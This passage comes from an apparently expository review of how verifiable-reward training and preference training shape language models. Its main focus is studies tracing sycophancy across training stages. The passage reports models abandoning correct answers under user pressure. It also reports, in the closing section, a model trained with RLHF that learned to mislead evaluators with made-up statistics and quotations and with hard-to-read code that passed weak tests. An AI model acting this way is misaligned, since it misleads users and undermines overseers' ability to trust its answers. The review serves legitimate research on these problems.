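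The model made no progress under ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward, as the ceiling argument predicts. The researchers then gave credit for the share of tests that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled, with hardly any program passing every test. They switched back to the pass/fail reward, and for about 450 more steps fewer than 1% of the programs worked. Then the success rate rose sharply, and by the end the model could solve the whole family of problems.

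The ceiling argument still holds for pass/fail rewards when the model starts with no successes. After the warm-up there were a few successes to reinforce, so an elicitation theorist could describe the last phase as amplification too. But the warm-up was also reinforcement learning, scored with the same tests, and no person or stronger model had shown the model a solution. This is the best evidence here that a verifier can lead a model to solutions that were, for practical purposes, missing at the start. The method works only where a failed attempt can earn partial credit, as when a program passes three tests out of ten. A wrong numerical answer usually can't be graded this way, because it doesn't show how close the reasoning came.

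The new skill also had limits. In a second set of tasks, models had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, they did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of familiar features, but poorly on cases that needed a different kind of solution.

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports an even sharper contrast after unusually long training. On many tasks, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no correct answers in a large number of attempts before reinforcement learning, and had a 100% pass rate afterwards. According to Sun and colleagues, the gains beyond the base model came from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that studies of this kind usually train on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how the model found its new strategy. The model may have learned to reason in a new way, or it may have learned to read an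 unfamiliar puzzle format that it had previously misread.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplemented reinforcement learning with a few solutions written by a teacher model. They let each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters make 256 attempts at every training problem. They then picked a few problems near the limit of what the model could solve, had the teacher write solutions, and trained the model on those before running GRPO. They did this three times, with 20 to 43 solutions per round. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

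Here a problem counted as new if the starting model had failed it 256 times. The five models had 538 such failures in total, and the curriculum turned 226 of them into successes. That would leave 312 unsolved, but the total afterwards was 350, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 problems that they could solve before.

The teacher did supply some of the missing ideas, although a few dozen solutions can't have covered hundreds of test problems one by one. I worry more about the measurements. For one Qwen model, the reported percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the study lists 86. The version of Qwen3-8B distilled from R1 solved only 15% of MATH500 at the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 50%. A limit that cut off the distilled model's long answers could explain this low score, in which case some of the improvement might come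 from learning to finish before the cutoff. The study makes a good case for the method, but it is weak evidence of how much the models' reasoning improved.

The order of the exercises can also matter, because practice on one task can make another harder to learn. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with verifiable rewards and tested it on instructions that a program can check. First-attempt success rose by 6.5%, but the best result out of 32 attempts fell by 9.8%. The training mainly changed which of its existing openings the model used to begin a response, and that choice affected how easily it could find solutions to maths problems. A curriculum can therefore keep a model from learning a later task if it makes the attempts needed to learn that task too rare to reward.

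### What frontier mathematics adds

All these experiments used fairly small models, but the most striking results come from much larger ones that outsiders know much less about. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The model later solved the one problem in the set that no AI system had solved.

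The corrections make the two scores not quite comparable, but they can't explain most of such a large difference. Any ceiling on what the whole process of building a model can achieve is well above the level of mid-2025 models.

Astra's score does not show which stage of training raised it. OpenAI has released neither Astra's base model nor a training record that would let anyone compare the model before and after RLVR. Pretraining may have improved, earlier models may have written better worked solutions for Astra to train on, or the finished model may have used more computation on each problem. The score is consistent both with RLVR building new skills and with RLVR bringing out skills that a much better base model already had. To tell which happened, researchers would need to give the base model many attempts at the same problems, check its reasoning as well as its answers, and repeat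 the test at several points during reinforcement learning.

### Learned or elicited?

Yuan and colleagues took the idea for their experiment from the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people acquire cognitive skills by combining ones they already have and then internalising the combination. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their model's shortcuts to chunking in chess, which William Chase and Herbert Simon described in 1973. Experienced players see a familiar group of pieces as a unit, while beginners have to look at each piece.

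A medical student may know how to take a history, read an ECG and look up the dose of a drug, and still be unable to manage a patient with chest pain. If she can do it after a year on the ward, we say that she learned the ability there, not that the ward only elicited it, even though she already had every part of it. By the same standard, the models that became able to handle nested functions or to take shortcuts learned those abilities too.

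Eliciting and teaching therefore differ by degree. Where a result falls between them depends on how rarely the model succeeded beforehand, how much help it needed besides a right-or-wrong signal, and how far the improvement extends to problems it did not practise on. Raising a model's score on a familiar test with random rewards is close to pure elicitation. The Manufactoria result is much closer to teaching, and most RLVR on school and competition maths is probably in between.

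The comparison with the student also suggests a limit to what practice can teach. A year of managing chest pain won't teach her to read a brain scan if she has never studied one. In tests by He and colleagues, practice on combined operations helped models only modestly with tasks that required skills missing from their training, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree.

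## At which stage of training does a model learn to please?

A model that abandons its answer of 11.25 millilitres because the parent's sister, a nurse, says 2.25 is showing sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Many researchers blame preference training, because raters often like to be agreed with. If they are right, a model learns to please only after it has learned most of what it knows, roughly as the comparison with doctors suggests. If the habit comes from pretraining instead, the model already has it when it starts training on tasks with an answer key.

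### An early disagreement

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to 2022. That year, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with prompts in which a user describes himself, states an opinion and asks a question with two possible answers. Large pretrained models already tended to choose the answer that matched the user's opinion, and RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported a similar tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. Agreement with users grew with model size, and instruction tuning raised it further.

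nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reran part of Perez's test and found almost no such tendency. OpenAI's base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% would be neutral. After a reader suggested a different ending for the prompt, the figures were 56.7% and 52.6%. Only some of OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

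Some agreement from a base model is just good prediction, like praise after "Your poem is", since people in the same conversation often share opinions. But nothing in Perez's prompts indicates that the assistant is a flatterer, so a well-calibrated base model shouldn't predict with near certainty that the assistant will agree. Both results could still be correct, because the models came from different companies and were trained on different text.

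### Deference and capitulation

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. Deference is moving towards a claim stated in the prompt, as when the parent's first message already includes the sister's 2.25. Capitulation is dropping an earlier answer when the user objects. The researchers measured both in 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from five lineages, each with a base model and at least one version trained further.

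To measure deference, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of each letter. They then calculated two quantities:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives 11.25 a probability of 60% and 2.25 a probability of 20%, for a gap of ln 3 = 1.1. After further training, the probabilities are 96% and 2%, and the gap is ln 48 = 3.9. If the nurse's opinion pushes both models toward 2.25 by 2, the base model now prefers 2.25 by about 2.5 to 1. The trained model still prefers 11.25 by 6.5 to 1, so it looks more independent, although the nurse's opinion influenced it just as much.

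Post-training, meaning all the stages after the base model, made the lead of the model's top answer over the runner-up about 2 to 20 times larger. The trained models therefore switched answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as hard. Accuracy rose by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA but changed by only a few points on the other three tests. The larger lead also makes a model's wrong answers harder to correct.

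Yao and colleagues next compared how strongly different speakers push a model. They made ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is almost always wrong, on four tests in each of five model lineages. In 196 of the 200 cases, the comparison came out the same way in the base model and its released descendant, so base models already rank sources much as their descendants do.

Deferring to a professor is often reasonable, so not all of it is sycophancy. On MMLU, however, a user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than a professor who just stated one. Larger base models gave relatively more weight to the professor. In Llama 3.1, a user's plain opinion moved the 8-billion-parameter model 0.75 log-odds more than a professor's did, but moved the 70-billion-parameter model only 0.13 more. In Qwen2.5, the professor's opinion moved the larger model more than the user's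 did.

The ranking also makes base models look more discerning than they are. A sentence that only mentions an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the professor's effect. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention, and the professor's effect was about one unit of log-odds larger. Post-training increased the professor's advantage over a bare mention to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama lineage. Deference therefore starts in pretraining, and later training can greatly strengthen it.

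Capitulation, by contrast, increased with post-training. After a model had answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. They could measure capitulation in three base models. Two gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of certainty. The third, Qwen2.5, exceeded 20% only on its least certain answers, and all three kept nearly all of their most certain ones. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up more correct answers than its base model did. The released models gave up over half of their low-certainty correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

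Preference training was not the only cause of capitulation. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest right after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. In OLMo-2, it increased at each stage from SFT to the released model.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied, "I think the answer is X", the post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally got right. When the same sentence came before the question, it changed only 12% to 52% of their answers. For most of these models, initial confidence made little difference, and every post-trained version of OLMo-2 switched on all of its most confident answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would be harder to sway when it was more confident. Qwen2.5's released version came closer to that pattern,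 switching on only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

The study uses a single letter from each model and only one reply from the user. It does not cover models that reason before answering. Such models might recheck the sum and keep the right dose, or they might find a reason to agree with the user.

### Three tests across three pipelines

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used longer answers and more varied tests. They followed SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every main stage of training. (Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.)

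In the first test, SycEval, the user disputes the model's answers to school maths and medical questions. The score is the share of disputes in which the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. The second, Perez's test, measures how often the model agrees with a user's opinions. The third, ELEPHANT, measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. All scores are percentages, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

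| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
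| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role and that most sycophancy is in place by the end of SFT.

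The 92% understates the importance of preference training in some cases. On the opinion test, a model that picked sides at random would score 50%, which is 54% of Tülu 3's score after preference training. Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points over its base model during SFT and another 7.2 during preference training, so preference training produced more than a third of the increase. The conclusion is much safer for ELEPHANT, where SFT added between 27 and 35 points and preference training added at most four.

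*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. The model's rate of "sycophantic agreement" more than doubled during DPO, so it must have started below 50%. Yang and colleagues' scores for OLMo 3 after SFT were all above 60% and couldn't have doubled. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Yang and colleagues' scores had less room to rise.

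Blank and colleagues' follow-up experiments suggest that preference training can make a model sycophantic even when no rater has rewarded agreement, because it can pass on the sycophancy of the model that wrote the preferred answers. Some of OLMo 3's preference data paired answers from one model, always treated as better, with answers from another, always treated as worse. Training on these pairs alone produced a more sycophantic model than training on the full preference data. In 15 further training runs, the trained model's sycophancy depended strongly on how much more sycophantic the first model was than the second.

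### Why the studies disagree about base models

On SycEval, all three base models gave in more often than their SFT versions, but Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers. Several features of the tests explain at least part of this discrepancy.

SycEval's user always names another answer and may also claim to be an expert, give an argument or cite an invented paper, whereas Yao and colleagues' bare objection does none of this. Both studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and when Yao and colleagues' user named an alternative, that model switched about half the time, fairly close to its 59.0% on SycEval. Half of SycEval's challenges also come in a new prompt before the question, so they measure deference rather than capitulation.

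The prompt format may also have encouraged base models to change their answers. The prompt Yang and colleagues used for base models shows the question, the first answer and the user's objection, and then ends with "Revised Answer:". In most documents, a revised answer differs from the original, so a model that is only continuing the text may change its answer without any tendency to please people.

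Yang and colleagues had another language model mark the free-form answers, while Yao and colleagues read probabilities directly. Base models' answers are particularly difficult to mark because they are often malformed. In one part of ELEPHANT, models had to say whether the writer of a post was at fault. SmolLM3's base model cleared 0.2% of writers whom the community had blamed, and OLMo 3's cleared 99.7%. Each model gave nearly the same label regardless of the post, so neither figure measures its willingness to please.

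Even so, these differences do not settle every conflict. Yao and colleagues cite a finding by Rifo Genadi and colleagues that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when simply challenged.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides the most detailed timeline, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Each test starts with a short moral story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers insert a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as though the model had given it. The user then states the opposite opinion, asks whether the model is sure, or makes a neutral remark.

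The neutral remark is an important control because models also change their verdicts without pressure. At the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped the inserted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai therefore subtract the rate after a neutral remark from the rate after an objection. SycEval has no neutral reply for comparison, so it may count some of a base model's instability as sycophancy.

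With this correction, capitulation still usually appeared before post-training. In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, the late part of pretraining when developers switch to a smaller, better set of text. This happened as the developers introduced instruction data. In Apertus, a model from another lineage, the effect stayed low until SFT, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon already capitulated at its earliest available checkpoint.

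Instruction data cannot be the whole cause, because Apertus's pretraining text also contained some. But the OLMo 3 result shows that it can be important to know whether a "base model" learned only from ordinary documents or also saw many examples of an assistant following instructions.

Huang and Cai's results conflict with Yao and colleagues' claim that capitulation comes mostly from post-training. This may be because Huang and Cai used moral rather than factual questions and asked models to defend verdicts they hadn't chosen, and models may be more likely to abandon an answer they would not have given.

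Huang and Cai also found that post-training affected which questions a model yielded on much more than how often it yielded. Across 29 lineages, the median change in capitulation between base and released model was only 11 percentage points, up or down. They then tested how well earlier checkpoints predicted the effect of an opposing opinion on six released models trained from shared bases. After accounting for verdicts that models drop anyway, the base model reduced the prediction error by at most 15%, while the checkpoint after each model's own DPO stage reduced it by 85% to 98%. Preference training can therefore leave the average almost unchanged and still determine on which questions a user can talk the model out of a right answer.

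### A model can represent flattery without flattering

A base model has to predict what flatterers write, much as Yudkowsky's actress has to predict other people's mistakes. It therefore needs some internal representation of flattery, whether or not it tends to flatter.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such representations in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3. They described one character with a trait such as sycophancy and another with the opposite trait, and had the model continue both descriptions. As it wrote, they recorded its activations, the numbers its network computes at each token. They then subtracted the average for the opposite character from the average for the character with the trait, which gave a direction called a persona vector. Adding the vector for sycophancy to a model's activations as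 it writes should make its text more sycophantic.

The researchers could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, although the effect for sycophancy was statistically significant at only some checkpoints. This suggests that later training uses a representation from pretraining rather than building a new one. We can't tell from this how often the model flatters people when nobody adds the vector.

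In OLMo 3, adding the sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO, and RLVR reduced the effect slightly further. But Blank and colleagues saw the model's sycophantic agreement more than double during DPO, so a weaker response to the vector is not evidence that a model has become less sycophantic. The effect may have shrunk because a model that already agrees more has less room to become more agreeable.

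Yang and colleagues used a similar vector to look for sycophancy in training data. SFT and preference data activated the vector about equally on average, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. They take these results as further evidence that models see most of their sycophantic examples during SFT.

This evidence is weaker than the test scores. A typical example from OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a maths problem about a farmer, Mr. Johnson, who weighs his cows to check a news report. The answer explains how to compare two averages and contains no flattery. The vector may partly reflect named characters and cheerful words, which Yang and colleagues noticed in the top datasets. Counting examples also doesn't account for how preference training works, since DPO learns from the difference between a preferred and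 a rejected answer. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers scored higher on average.

### What changes after RLVR

The final checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come after a stage of RLVR, so they show how sycophancy changed when models that already had these habits were trained on checkable tasks. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, a larger increase than SFT and DPO had produced together. The increase was largest for political opinions, from 75.2% to 93.0%. In Tülu 3, agreement rose only from 92.0% to 93.5%, but it was already near the maximum. Its capitulation score could have risen much further but hardly changed, going from 45.1% to 45.7%. ELEPHANT scores changed by about one point or less in both models. Blank and colleagues found that the agreement OLMo 3 had gained during DPO persisted through RLVR.

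Training with answer keys may not explain the increase in OLMo 3, because developers can also include chat prompts in this stage and have a language model mark the answers. If OLMo 3's developers did so, the marking model's preferences could be the cause. Rewards for following instructions might also encourage a model to go along with users more generally. Yang and colleagues could not examine the answers from this stage because the developers released only the prompts and rewards.

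Separating SycEval's maths questions from its medical ones gives a more useful picture. The figures are again the percentage of disputes in which the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one:

| Model and subject | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, maths | 65.6 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 25.2 |
| SmolLM3, medical | 66.1 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| OLMo 3, maths | 76.8 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
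| OLMo 3, medical | 84.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3, maths | 54.6 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Tülu 3, medical | 61.2 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 71.9 |

The base models gave in to the user about equally often in maths and medicine, or slightly more often in medicine. After SFT, all three defended right answers much better in maths than in medicine. One plausible reason is that a model can redo a sum and find that the user's figure is wrong, but can't check a medical fact in a similar way. The marking may also contribute, because it is harder to tell whether a paragraph of medical advice matches a reference answer than whether two numbers are equal.

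In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the improvement in maths came mainly during SFT, before RLVR. RLVR then barely changed Tülu 3 but made OLMo 3 worse at defending its maths answers, although maths is the standard example of a checkable subject.

SmolLM3 improved before SFT, but its resistance was narrow. After mid-training on reasoning text, the model gave up only 8.2% of its correct maths answers, and SFT then raised that figure to 37.0%. Yet the mid-trained version sided with users' opinions on topics such as politics and philosophy 96.1% of the time, more than any other version of SmolLM3.

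Some evidence favours RLVR. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jiseung Hong and colleagues tested 17 models in longer conversations and found that training for reasoning made models more resistant to pressure, while alignment tuning made them less resistant. Huang and Cai also tested five versions of OLMo 3 that, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Using the base model to predict where the trained model would yield removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error. In at least some of these versions, reinforcement learning largely preserved the base model's weak points instead of repairing or replacing them.

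### Examples written by other assistants

SFT doesn't involve a rater, so the large increases at that stage don't seem to come from people's preferences. Yang and colleagues accordingly place more responsibility on developers, who choose the training data. But assistants from leading AI companies wrote a sizeable portion of the SFT examples for these models, so the models may have learned habits that raters rewarded in those assistants, as they can from assistants' text in pretraining. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements can't detect this.

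The advice questions in ELEPHANT give some reason to suspect that SFT teaches models to please. Replies from ordinary people validated the user's feelings 19% of the time, and the three base models did so 22% to 30% of the time. After SFT, the range was 65% to 84%. Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, and leaving those out raises their range to 37% to 47%, which is still well below the range after SFT.

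Yang and colleagues made a first attempt to check this by scoring a collection of human preference data with their sycophancy vector. The human data scored lower than the SFT and preference data of all three models, which is what we would expect if assistants had added much of the flattery. But the same vector gave high scores to the problem about Mr. Johnson's cows. A better test would be to train two copies of a base model on the same questions, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from a preference-trained assistant, and compare how often each gives in.

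## If the skill comes from human text, can a verifier still separate being right from being liked?

Critics can use the evidence on elicitation to make a simple argument against the comparison with professional education. RLVR mostly brings out what the base model could already do, and the base model learned to do it by imitating human text, much of which was written to be liked. On this argument, the skill depends on approval even though no rater takes part in RLVR.

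Each step of this argument overstates the evidence. RLVR taught some models to nest functions or take shortcuts that they had practically never managed before, so it can do more than elicit skills a model already has. Models can also become more skilled than the people whose text they learned from, as some chess models did when they outplayed everyone in their training data. And some text depends on approval more than other text does, as with the arithmetic worksheet and the praise under the poem.

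The conclusion would not follow even if RLVR only elicited what the base model had already learned, because where a habit came from and why it became common are separate questions. Suppose a trainee doctor starts examining abdomens in a particular way because a consultant she admires does it, but keeps doing it because the scans confirm what she finds. She would have dropped the habit if the scans had kept contradicting her. Similarly, a base model may have learned to double-check sums from people showing off on a maths forum. If RLVR then makes double-checking more common because it leads to more right answers, approval no longer explains why the model does it.

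But the scans can correct the trainee only when her method and a worse one lead to different findings.

### How a reward changes a model's habits

The penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point is usually a constant, β, times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If training found the best possible balance between reward and penalty, each answer would end up with this probability:

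new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a right answer and a wrong one start at 50% each, and the verifier gives them rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the right answer gets a weight of e, or about 2.72, and the wrong one a weight of 1, so the right answer rises to 73%. With β = 0.25, the penalty is weaker and the right answer rises to 98%. Practical methods such as PPO only approximate this ideal.

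Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to work out which habits a reward strengthens. (They define β the other way up, so that a larger β means more pressure.) Let w be an answer's weight, exp(reward/β), and let g be 1 if the answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. With all averages taken over the old model's answers, the new share of answers with the trait is

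average(g × w) / average(w)

The old share was average(g). Subtracting it gives the change:

change = [average(g × w) − average(g) × average(w)] / average(w)

The part in square brackets is the covariance of g and w. It is positive, and the trait becomes more common, when answers with the trait have higher weights on average than the others. If their weights are lower on average, the trait becomes less common. It makes no difference where the model learned the trait. The old probability does matter, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, which is the simplest form of the ceiling argument about RLVR.

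When the reward is either 1 or 0, the weight takes only two values, so a habit's covariance with the weight has the same sign as its covariance with being right. A perfectly accurate verifier therefore strengthens any habit that correlates with right answers on its tasks and weakens any that correlates with wrong ones.

### Working it out or taking the hint

Suppose every training question comes with a suggested answer, like the sister's 2.25 millilitres. In 30% of attempts, the model works out the answer itself, and 80% of those answers are right. In the other 70%, it repeats the suggestion, which is right half the time. Training keeps only the correct attempts and shifts the model's behaviour to match them. This is the limit of the formula when β is close to zero and wrong answers have almost no weight.

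In the first round, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all attempts use independent work and succeed, and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 follow the suggestion and succeed. Independent work therefore accounts for 0.24/0.59, or 41%, of the successes. The covariance gives the same result, since (0.24 − 0.3 × 0.59)/0.59 is 0.107, which raises the share from 30% to 41%. With new questions and the same success rates, four more rounds raise it to 52%, 64%, 74% and 82%.

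Without the suggestions, a model inclined to follow them works out the answer itself and is right 80% of the time, just like a model inclined to ignore them. Both inclinations earn the same reward, so the covariance is zero and the share stays at 30% however long training continues. The model may get much better at arithmetic and still be as ready as before to give way to the sister.

The quality of the suggestions matters as well:

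| How often the suggestion is right | Independent share after five rounds |
|---|---|
| 20% | over 99% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 95% | 15% |

In the last row, training with the verifier teaches the model to defer to the suggestions, which is right because they are better than its own work. The model can also learn to defer on hard problems, even when the suggestions are mediocre. If it solves only 10% of the problems by itself, it gets more reward by repeating suggestions that are right half the time.

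This example leaves out a lot, including that a real model could learn to check a suggestion before using it, which would work better than either habit. A real model also uses the same parameters for every question, so practice without suggestions may still change how it responds to suggestions. The formula does not predict the direction of that change, which might have contributed to the rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions during its RLVR stage.

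Published training sets contain little that would separate being right from pleasing the user. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's developers combined the training problems from GSM8K and MATH with instructions whose constraints a program can check. School maths problems seldom include a wrong answer that someone hopes to hear confirmed. With an instruction such as a word limit, training rewards the model for doing exactly what the user asked, so the right answer is also the pleasing one. Tülu 3 was trained on the same kinds of task, and its tendency to abandon right answers hardly changed during RLVR.

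*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similarly selective effect on how OLMo 3 judges sources. On a scale where zero means no discrimination, the model's score for telling sound methods from incoherent ones was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO and 0.61 after two rounds of RLVR. Its score for telling real statistics from fabricated ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. One possible reason is that maths exercises reward a model for following an argument but supply figures it has to accept.

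### Approval as the reward

The covariance result holds for any reward, including a score that predicts what raters will like. With such a reward, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if answers that agree get higher weights than answers that correct it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) derives much the same condition from a simpler, two-action model, where flattery is the better action if it gets favourable labels more often than honesty does.

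For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the change as

change = p(1 − p) × (average weight when agreeing − average weight when correcting) / average weight

where p is the old share of agreeing answers. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. Suppose agreeing answers have twice the weight of correcting ones. A model that agreed with the false belief 50% of the time will then agree 67% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2%.

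This partly supports the idea that good schooling protects against later pressure to please. A model that already gives the right dose with high probability produces few wrong answers for preference training to amplify. But the protection is limited, because the second model would also end up agreeing half the time if agreeing answers had 100 times the weight. When β is small, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can raise the average weight that much.

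Shapira and colleagues also derive when raters' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. If that assumption fits the raters, and the data are unlimited, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of their beating correcting answers is positive. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.)

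This condition differs from raters preferring agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten equally common corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is exceptionally clear, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10 = −0.09. The reward model therefore scores corrections slightly higher on average, because the raters' strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs their mild preference for agreement over the other nine.

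To see what real reward models favour, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the researchers scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The endorsements got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. That is a large share for a signal meant to improve answers, although the corrections scored higher on most questions.

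They then tested the prediction about direction with best-of-N sampling, where a program draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N led to more endorsements of the mistake on questions where the reward favoured endorsement, and fewer on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. The main weakness of the test is that the answers used to measure the reward were written under instruction, and may differ from those a model would give without it.

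Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If they often share it, a person who rates answers to her own questions should reward sycophancy more than an independent rater would. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. If agreeing answers have twice the weight of correcting ones, a penalty of β × ln 2 cancels the advantage exactly. In practice, this requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. On checkable tasks, an answer key can be used to identify the false beliefs.

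### A habit that no rater rewarded

OLMo 3 gave in to users more often after preference training, and raters' fondness for agreement does not explain why. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the rate at which the model gave up a right answer when a user objected rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. But the preference data did not favour agreement. A language model classified 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with a view expressed in the prompt. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time.

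In half of the preference data, a large Qwen3 model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

The covariance result can still explain this if we look at the reward that DPO effectively used. On these pairs, DPO pushes the model towards whatever the large Qwen3 model is more likely to write than the small one. That includes giving in to users, even though hardly any of the pairs showed a user objecting, and a developer who checked the data for flattery would have found almost none. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the contrast between the two teachers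 mattered.

### When the rater cannot see the evidence

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports the best-known experiment in which approval rose but correctness did not. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more when they judged correctly. After the model was trained on a reward made for the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model made up convincing statistics and quotations, and wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried.

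In the programming experiment, the training reward came from a program that ran the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34, rather than from a person or a model of people's preferences. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators themselves. Training with a verifier that checks as little as a hurried rater can therefore produce a model that misleads such raters.

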